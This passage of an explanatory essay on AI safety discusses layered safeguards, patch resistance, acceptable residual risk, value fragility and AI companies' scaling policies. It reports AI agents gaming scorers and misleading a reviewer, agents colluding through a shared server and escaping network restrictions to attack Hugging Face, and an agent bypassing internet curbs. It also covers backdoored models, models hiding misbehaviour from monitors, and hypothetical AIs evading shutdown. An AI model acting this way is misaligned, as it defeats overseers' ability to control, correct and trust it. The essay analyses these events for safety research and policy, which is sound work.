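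Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but using them would mean accepting a much weaker product. Dung and Mai doubt that a company would do this while its rivals race ahead, though they suggest that publicly funded projects might. They would also keep some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to agents like Thornley's, which have no preference about how long they keep running.

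Dung and Mai see most promise in combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. But as far as they know, nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose system, and they base its resistance to deception on mathematical results that hold under ideal conditions.

The combination also looks weaker if deception and collusion tend to occur together. Two AIs that are hiding their aims have a reason to cooperate against the judge. If they did, both techniques could fail at once, representation engineering because of the deception and debate because of the collusion. The table doesn't show this risk because it puts deception and collusion in separate columns.

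A "yes" in the table also doesn't show how likely a technique is to fail. Suppose a condition that can make ten safeguards fail is present in 2 per cent of cases. If each safeguard then has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, all ten fail together in about one case in 50,000 overall. If each has a 95 per cent chance, all ten fail together in about one case in 80. Dung and Mai would have to write "yes" for all ten safeguards either way.

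Dung and Mai reached most of the entries by argument, without experiments, and some entries conflict with the paper's text. They mention deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. They also call rapid progress a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear, and in one passage they call deception the only weakness of representation engineering. They describe the work as exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety tests, which may fail in different ways from training.

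They do cite one experiment in which several layers of training failed together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied a model with a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in its prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. More experiments of this kind could replace the yes-or-no answers with measured failure rates.

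### Should developers patch a design or abandon it?

In a 2013 discussion of Fox and Sotala's article on the Singularity Institute's plan, one commenter wanted to confine an AI and add triggers that would go off if it did something wrong. Any of these layers might fail, but the commenter pointed out that an AI was less likely to get past two layers than one, unless they always failed together or one weakened another.

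Another reader expected a superhuman AI to find a single weakness that nobody had thought of, making the layers almost certain to fail together. The commenter accused this reader of "ascribing magical powers" to the AI. They were disagreeing about the value of *c* in the formula, and neither had any data on it. A third reader observed that extra layers can improve safety without making a badly designed AI safe enough to build. If one layer leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster and another halves it, the remaining 30 per cent is far too high.

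Yudkowsky thought it was stupid to rely on people to outwit a hostile AI smarter than they were. He was more interested in a tripwire, code that would halt the AI as soon as it started looking for a way to deceive its programmers. For the tripwire to survive when the AI rewrote itself, the AI would have to prefer being halted and examined to carrying on. Building an AI with that preference is close to the shutdown problem.

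He regarded such measures as fallbacks. He thought a tripwire was useful because it might show developers that their approach was unsafe while they could still abandon it. He considered it suicidal to fix the problem that triggered the tripwire and then declare the AI back on track.

A calculation supports him. Suppose half of a team's designs are dangerous, and an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. If the team abandons every design that sets off the alarm and starts again, about 9 per cent of the designs it finally accepts will be dangerous. Now suppose the team instead patches each design that sets off the alarm and tests it again, but the patches never remove the danger. Every dangerous design will eventually pass, so half of the accepted designs will be dangerous, the same as with no alarm.

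On these assumptions, a new design would be safe half the time, so patching works as well as starting again only if a patch removes the danger at least half the time. Patching compares less well if it also makes the danger harder to detect. Großmann cites work suggesting that this can happen. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can encourage it to hide its misbehaviour.

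Yudkowsky's advice is too strict for a fault that people understand. When the weapons filter fails in Welsh, the engineers know they trained it only in English, and they can test a repaired filter in languages they did not use for the repair. The advice is most relevant when an alarm goes off and nobody can explain why. Even then, a company that has to throw away an expensive model after every alarm has a reason to install fewer alarms or make them less sensitive. It would help to decide, before spending the money, which alarms will end a project.

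### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the position that nobody can fully align a robot that keeps learning new tasks. People disagree about which values it should follow and who should choose them, values change, and engineers may be unable to give a machine all the exceptions. Getting closer to full alignment is not enough either, because a robot that nearly always behaves well could still learn to do something unacceptable. They therefore try to define when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

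They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall however carefully someone designs it, so the builder avoids great heights, hard ground and sharp edges. European law already requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it does not fully settle how they should decide. They propose three conditions:

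- The risk must be *limited*. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, who is exposed to it, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether small harms could add up to a large one.
- The risk must be *justified*. This depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether people who are harmed can get protection or compensation.
- The judgement must be *modifiable*, so that people can change it when circumstances change. Some playground equipment that used to be safe now burns children because the climate is hotter.

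They would introduce robots in stages. Developers first test what a robot can do and make sure its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities. Experts then decide where it would be suitable. An organisation such as a museum or hospital tries it under supervision before people can have one at home. If a problem appears, those in charge can stop or return to an earlier stage. If they cannot credibly limit the risk, they should not use the robot.

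The requirement to justify a risk covers whether the people exposed to it had a real choice, which the ALARP comparison can miss. A mine owner compares what a safeguard would cost the owner with the danger to the miners. The miners may have accepted the job only because there was no other work, and van Lier and colleagues would not count that as a justification. An AI company is in a similar position if it decides how much risk to impose on people who have never used its products.

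The framework works well for small, repairable harms but is harder to apply to irreversible ones. A cleaning robot that often bumps into table legs could be acceptable, because the damage is slight and the owner can switch it off. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out flying, since the FAA accepts a small chance of a crash. They may mean only that a low probability is not enough by itself, but then somebody still has to decide how low it should be, and they give no figure.

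Air travel is easier to accept partly because people can learn from a crash. The deaths are irreversible, but investigators can look for the cause and regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type. People can still modify their judgement about the aircraft after a crash. They may be unable to do this if an AI system escapes human control or a company publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy. For harms like these, van Lier and colleagues' requirement that the judgement be modifiable protects people only if they notice the danger and act before the harm happens.

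Introducing a system in stages also works only if its early behaviour is a good guide to its later behaviour. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to animals, which act unpredictably but within the limits of their bodies. A robot arm cannot reach beyond its length, but the limits of a language model with internet access are much harder to define. Such a model might also behave well under supervision and differently afterwards. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work, so their framework is incomplete for those systems, and a company that used it to justify releasing one would be making a claim that they did not make.

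Großmann agrees with defenders of approximate alignment that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures accumulate and can spread. Whether this matters depends on what each failure does. A chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day, with one in a million harmful, gives ten harmful answers a day. If these are rude remarks, the company can probably tolerate them, but even one usable weapon design may be too many.

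Großmann also argues that separate safety claims do not together establish that a whole system is safe. A group of agents may behave badly even if each was trained to behave well. Someone may also be able to combine several harmless answers into harmful information, which a filter that reads one answer at a time would miss. Großmann wants developers and public institutions to monitor for such effects and respond quickly. That should help with harms that build up gradually, but, like a modifiable judgement, it is of limited use when the first failure cannot be undone.

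When harm would be irreversible, developers may find it easier to limit the damage a failure can do than to show that failures are rare enough. The FAA includes limiting damage among its methods of fail-safe design, along with backups and keeping systems separate. A company probably cannot show that an AI agent will misbehave less than once in a billion tasks, but it may be able to show that an agent with no internet access, no money to spend and no way to copy itself could do little damage if it misbehaved. The company would have to test those restrictions as rigorously as any other safeguard, and would give up whatever work the agent could have done without them.

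## Can a flawed solution be repaired once it is in use?

A company that limits the damage an AI agent can do also gets a chance to find and fix the agent's faults. If developers always get that chance, they can release flawed solutions and improve them later. But if some failures would leave nobody able to fix anything, developers have to find the flaws that could cause those failures before they happen. People who disagree about which flaws to accept often also disagree about how many chances developers will have to fix them.

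### Fixing faults as they appear

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, expects plenty of chances to repair a flawed solution. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In his view, no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

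The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety in his criticism of AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at an advanced stage and use AI to research alignment before continuing. In a passage quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Decker writes that there is no grand theory of why planes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test in advance, add backups and watch for warning signs, but nobody tries to stop flying saucers from crashing before they have been invented. Decker expects people to patch AI in the same way, and expects alignment "to happen by default".

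Aviation shows that repair can achieve a lot, but regulators don't rely on it alone. The FAA also sets limits on failure in advance. The comparison applies to AI only if people can still investigate after a failure, as they can after a plane crash.

Suppose a line of AI systems has 20 serious faults, and developers discover each one through a failure. If each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being impossible to recover from, the developers have about an 82 per cent chance of recovering from all 20. If the chance is 10 per cent, that falls to about 12 per cent. Fixing faults after they cause failures is therefore a sound plan only while nearly every failure is recoverable, however fast the developers learn.

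### Alexander's reply to Decker

Alexander replied in 2026 by asking whether Decker's plan would work on Decker. In his story, Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons make him do their paperwork. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. When he asks what will stop the copies from revolting, one demon says that beatings have always worked. Another says that nobody can learn to control strong slaves without practising on some.

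The demons can't tell whether their prisoner has lost the wish to escape or is waiting for a better chance, because he would behave the same either way. ARC's two reporters pose the same problem, since they give identical answers wherever people can check.

Decker could object that Alexander assumes his conclusion by using a human prisoner as his example. People want to be free, whereas an AI might have only scattered faults, as an engine does. Alexander answers that nobody knows in detail how penalising a behaviour changes a model internally. A child punished for stealing cookies may learn that stealing is wrong, or may learn not to get caught. Developers reward models for passing tests, including some that are impossible to pass honestly, and penalise the cheating they detect, so a model does best by cheating without being detected.

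Alexander mentions some evidence against his own worry, a small body of research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to very different situations. A fault that stays within one kind of task is easier to find and remove. His reply gives a strong reason to doubt that alignment will happen by default, but it doesn't show that repair will fail.

### The failure that nobody can correct

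Yudkowsky and Soares think partial alignment is "still likely to be catastrophic". On *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they argue that an AI can behave well 95 per cent of the time today for many reasons, most of which give no assurance about what it would do with much more power.

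Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that researchers can safely study only weak AIs, but most need to understand the first AI powerful enough that people couldn't undo its failure. That AI will differ from the weak ones in many important ways, and researchers would have to deal with all of those differences in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and they don't think alignment is mature.

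Garriga-Alonso's point about smooth progress is only a partial answer. If progress is smooth, each model is a better guide to the next, so developers who fix one model's faults have probably fixed some of its successor's. But there is still a point beyond which a failure is permanent, and developers could pass it gradually without noticing. What a model can do also changes around that point. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that problems seem especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, partly because they can then hide what they are doing.

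The optimists in the same article are mostly optimistic about present systems. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has found that basic methods for supervising stronger AIs work better than he expected, but he expects many of them to fail once models are far more capable than people. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, which would still be an enormous risk for developers to take.

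### Patch resistance

Even a failure that people survive may be hard to fix. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant when most simple fixes would only make it reappear in another form. It gives two main causes.

A repair can fail when the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal. In Arbital's example, programmers write a shutdown function into an AI, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more if it keeps running. The programmers then subtract a million points from the AI's score if it deletes the function or stops it from working. The AI lets itself be shut down but arranges to restart afterwards. When the programmers penalise that too, the AI builds a second AI to continue its work while it is off.

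Each patch blocks one plan without changing the AI's reason for choosing it, so the AI moves to the next best plan, which is usually similar. Suppose an AI scores 10 points for doing a task honestly, and there are 50 ways to cheat that score between 90 and 100. Blocking the best of them lowers the AI's best available score by only about a point. It will keep cheating until the programmers have blocked all 50, including any they haven't thought of. They wouldn't need to find and block every way to cheat if they could make honest work score higher than cheating.

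The other cause is that what people want is complicated. Programmers who want an AI to make people happy might tell it to produce smiles, and the AI proposes to pin people's lips into position. If they ask instead for the brain states that go with smiling, it proposes heroin. If they rule out drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. Each correction specifies one more detail of what people want, but the AI finds another extreme solution that the instructions still allow.

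Arbital warns that anything programmers had to patch until it worked will probably break when the AI becomes much more capable, since it can then find more ways around the patches. But a problem that resists patching can still have a solution. Early AI researchers wanted programs to reason that a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. They tried using rules of logic, but needed more and more special cases. Networks of causes and probabilities later handled such reasoning compactly. Researchers had needed a better way to represent the problem, and adding exceptions wasn't leading them to one.

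Language models have weakened the argument from complicated values, at least in its original form. Garriga-Alonso points out that a model trained on human writing understands human values fairly well, so programmers don't have to resort to a crude definition of happiness such as smiling. But a model can understand what people want without being guided by it. An AI that knows it is cheating has the kind of fault that Arbital illustrates with the shutdown button.

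### How small an error can be catastrophic?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how closely an agent's values have to match people's for the agent to be safe to deploy. In the paper's model, people give every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and researchers deploy the agent after checking that its values are close enough to these. A value function is catastrophic if, as an agent pursuing it gains more and more power, the expected value for people always falls to the lowest possible level.

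Their simplest example has two trains approaching a junction. People value letting both go straight at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues describe one kind of agent that begins by choosing at random and favours the outcomes it values more strongly as its power *k* grows. It chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*kg*</sup>, where *g* is the value it gives that outcome. In the junction example, this works out as follows:

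| Power (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Average value for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

A strong agent with this error crashes the trains nearly every time, but a weak one does barely worse than chance, so a short trial of the weak agent might not reveal the error.

Cross and colleagues prove results for three kinds of check:

- **Counting disagreements.** The world has a finite number of states, and the agent may disagree with people about a certain share of them. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, one disagreement is enough for a catastrophe. Twenty switches can be set in just over a million ways, so the check would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. If people do consider some states perfect, and give at least three different values overall, a catastrophic agent has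 to be wrong about all the perfect states and one more. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, that means 101 errors.
- **Allowing a tolerance.** The world varies continuously, and the agent's values may differ from people's by more than a set amount only in rare cases. However strict the researchers make this check, some catastrophic agent passes it. Its values can match people's almost everywhere, with one very narrow spike at the worst possible state.
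- **Caring about the same things.** The agent wants more of everything people want more of, but may strike a different balance. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. When the possible outcomes are bounded, an agent that passes can push human value down to a given level exactly when people put that little value on some outcome where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

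These theorems show that catastrophic agents can pass the checks, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their agent with the spike isn't "particularly natural", and that they expect most natural agents to be well aligned if the check is strict. The results also concern what happens as power grows without limit. In the model, the researchers check the agent only once, before it starts work, so the theorems don't cover a developer who can watch the agent and correct it.

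Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. One is the quantiliser, which picks at random from its best options, such as the top 1 per cent. If an agent has a million options, that leaves 10,000, and if one of those is a disaster, the agent will pick it on average once in 10,000 decisions. An agent that always takes its top-rated option would pick the disaster every time if it had mistakenly rated it highest. The quantiliser performs somewhat worse, but it gives people more time to notice the error.

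### Ten failures with known tests

Repair works best when developers know what the fault is and can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could make such repairs themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), inventing facts and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to remove the fault from a small open model by retraining it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already described a system that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

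The agents read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model on one chip for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could keep trying for up to 48 hours. They could read one another's results, but were not allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap that the repair closed:

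(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, where an ordinary average would have given it 60 per cent. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

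The main test used a further benchmark that the agents never saw. On it, the top method outperformed the original model for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when the agents worked with only one, their repairs didn't carry over to new tests.

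The successful repairs were improvements that left some of the faults in place. In side experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. It did much better on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent and the human researchers' ideas closed 20 per cent. That comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it.

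Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed any trick that this model tends to overlook. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the results.

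They chose these ten failures because good tests already existed for them, and they contrast these failures with problems like eliciting latent knowledge, where answers are hard to check. The method needs a score for the agent to improve, so it can't be used on a new or rare failure until somebody has noticed the failure and written a test for it. The paper's title, which includes the words "well-characterized", fits the evidence better than the broader title used on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

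### A fix that lasted one day

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI argues for repair. While staff were trying out a model built for very long tasks, it did things that no existing test had covered, such as working round restrictions to publish a result on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained it to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that watches a whole series of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion.

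OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it worked out that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which came from security tests that ran with reduced safeguards. The tests measured how well models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give these dates:

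| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared software server |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a security test, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the server fails, OpenAI closes the security hole and takes the server offline, which also clears the messages |
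| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects the activity and connects it to the attack |

The agents got around the repair within about a day of the tests resuming, using a close variant of their earlier method. This resembles patch resistance but isn't a clean test of it, because OpenAI was fixing a security hole. The people in charge of the response hadn't understood that agents were using the server to cooperate, and nobody had yet tried to fix the cooperation.

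The repair also did not change the model or its tasks. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the hole was open. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had reinforced them. The security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. After the repair, agents with impossible tasks still had a strong reason to look for another way to cheat.

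Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A few agents refused, but those that joined did so even though they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Because they already understood what people wanted, explaining the rules to them more clearly would probably not have been enough to stop them.

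The main weakness in Decker's comparison with aircraft is that the agents worked together. A cracked engine in one aircraft doesn't cause cracks in others, but once one agent had found a way around a restriction, hundreds could use it. Alexander emphasizes this difference. He also concedes that the attack is slightly weaker evidence of a general problem than it appears, because it grew out of one badly designed test and companies may stop giving their models impossible tasks.

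People did survive this failure, though, and learned a lot from it. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. These changes address why the agents misbehaved as well as the routes they used. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the company improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour during the investigation, and a monitor should catch an incident its designers have just studied.

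No independent group has evaluated the repairs. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. The scope of their review did not include the company's plans for fixing the problem. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Decker's argument also depends on such investigations, because aviation learned from its crashes partly through investigators who didn't work for the manufacturer.

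### Another way out in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions again. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was in training and had to answer a question using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The incident disproved the claim in OpenAI's safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The safety case had also claimed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

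Monitoring did produce an alert. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This alert may not have been one of the most severe.

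This is an improvement on July. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack, but this time it stopped a single agent within hours. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than the earlier ones. OpenAI abandoned the model involved and paused other work on its most capable models.

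The agent's behaviour is less encouraging, because it did something that OpenAI said its training already penalised. Training works gradually, so one lapse doesn't prove that the penalty would have failed in the end, and it is unclear how much of the new training from August this model had received. But a developer can't treat a behaviour as fixed just because training now penalises it.

OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says that either one would have stopped this agent. Its engineers can confirm this by repeating what the agent did. They will learn more by having people who didn't design the blocks look for a different way out, because the agents did not reuse the old route after the July repair.

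## What have AI companies done when they could not meet their own safety standards?

OpenAI could tell that its safeguards had failed in September because it had written down beforehand what they were supposed to do. The leading AI companies have also published broader standards for what they must do before training or releasing a dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three of these policies and reports that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards fall short.

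AI companies' safety policies are voluntary, and each company interprets its own policy and can rewrite it. A company that can't meet its own standard may therefore stop until it can or change the standard, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each done both.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the policy, Anthropic promised to use stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous. Each set of safeguards is called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and higher levels are stricter, so ASL-3 is stricter than ASL-2.

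One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do this needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

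Anthropic also planned for the case where the safeguards weren't ready. It could use temporary measures that were quicker to put in place, provided they gave the same assurance. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that training produces) if they might be stolen. It would not train any equally capable model in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

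Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list contains the most demanding requirements, including a strong argument that an AI able to automate research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

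It kept a promise to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defined these as models able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't yet secure a dangerous model | Pause training of comparable or stronger models | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | The same | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
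| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | The same | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| A competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk | May go ahead, but must publish a comparison if its case depends on one |

A footnote in the older policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to, and this created a serious risk for the world. If Anthropic did so, it would have to put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

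The rewrite made this exception close to the normal rule. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to pause unless it had reason to think a competitor was being reckless. Under the 2026 policy, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that everyone who will have one can make it safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases the new policy probably won't require a delay, although the old one would have required a pause.

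### Was the change justified?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

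Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but they had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND calls a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would undermine the purpose of the policy.

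Anthropic was right to narrow its promise openly rather than adopt easy definitions, which would have kept the old label while requiring less, and outsiders might not have noticed. But narrowing a claim protects people only if they then rely on it less. For example, a company that vouches for its weapons filter only in English can have its chatbot decline requests in Welsh. Anthropic set no matching limit on how capable its models could become.

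The three reasons also don't support the change equally well. Ambiguous test results are new evidence, but they mean that Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models were safe, which is a reason for more caution. Anthropic was more cautious at first, and applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. If security against the best state hackers is impossible today, a company with no competitors could wait. The argument for the change therefore depends mostly on competition, and Anthropic largely agrees, since it calls the difficulty a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

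Whether this is right depends on how much good the careful company does by staying. Suppose its models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its competitors' models add 10. Pausing would remove the company's 1 point, so continuing is safer only if its research, example and lobbying reduce the competitors' 10 points by more than 1. That is possible, but it would be very hard to measure, and the company has a financial interest in believing it.

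Other companies can use the same argument. If five companies each add 2 points, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the risk in place, and none of them stops. Anthropic tries to guard against this by requiring itself to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own share is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on changes to the policy, must also both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't require anyone to stop.

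Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The company changed the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind, so the change did not come from getting used to repeated failures. Critics can reasonably answer that a promise to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic withdrew it before then.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, supports Anthropic's position with reservations. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

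Anthropic has since moved back a little. An April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.4, from July, adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider would find it almost impossible to show that Anthropic had broken it.

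### Smaller changes that are easier to miss

Anthropic's earlier revisions look more like the shuttle programme. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it had promised tests every three months but finished one round three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

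Anthropic judged that all four of its lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance. Its new policy allowed six months between rounds of testing. Anthropic also noted that existing methods couldn't predict the safety margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Vaughan found the same sequence at NASA. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because a three-day delay is far less serious than a burned seal. Anthropic also had a reason besides convenience for the longer interval, since rushed tests tend to be worse. The missing safety margin is more troubling, because Anthropic had learned that it couldn't reliably meet the requirement but not that the requirement was unnecessary.

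A change to a footnote in May 2025 mattered more. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop people, including company insiders, from stealing a model. The only insiders it explicitly left out were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened this exception to cover every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. The exception now covered the employees best placed to steal a model's weights, because Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

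Anthropic called this a minor revision. Later the same month, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models for the first time. The timing doesn't prove that it would have failed the earlier version, and it may be unreasonable to expect any company to stop a determined thief who is allowed to use the system. Anthropic also recorded the change publicly. But the standard kept its name, so someone who read in June that a model met ASL-3 would not have known that the standard had covered more potential thieves at the start of May. Of Anthropic's policy changes, this one is the most like NASA's decision to redefine a failed turbine blade.

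Anthropic has revised a threshold in ways that made it harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. In February 2026, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team, perhaps a moderately resourced one with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised this in May, saying it wanted to follow the threat more closely. In the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapon needs only to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

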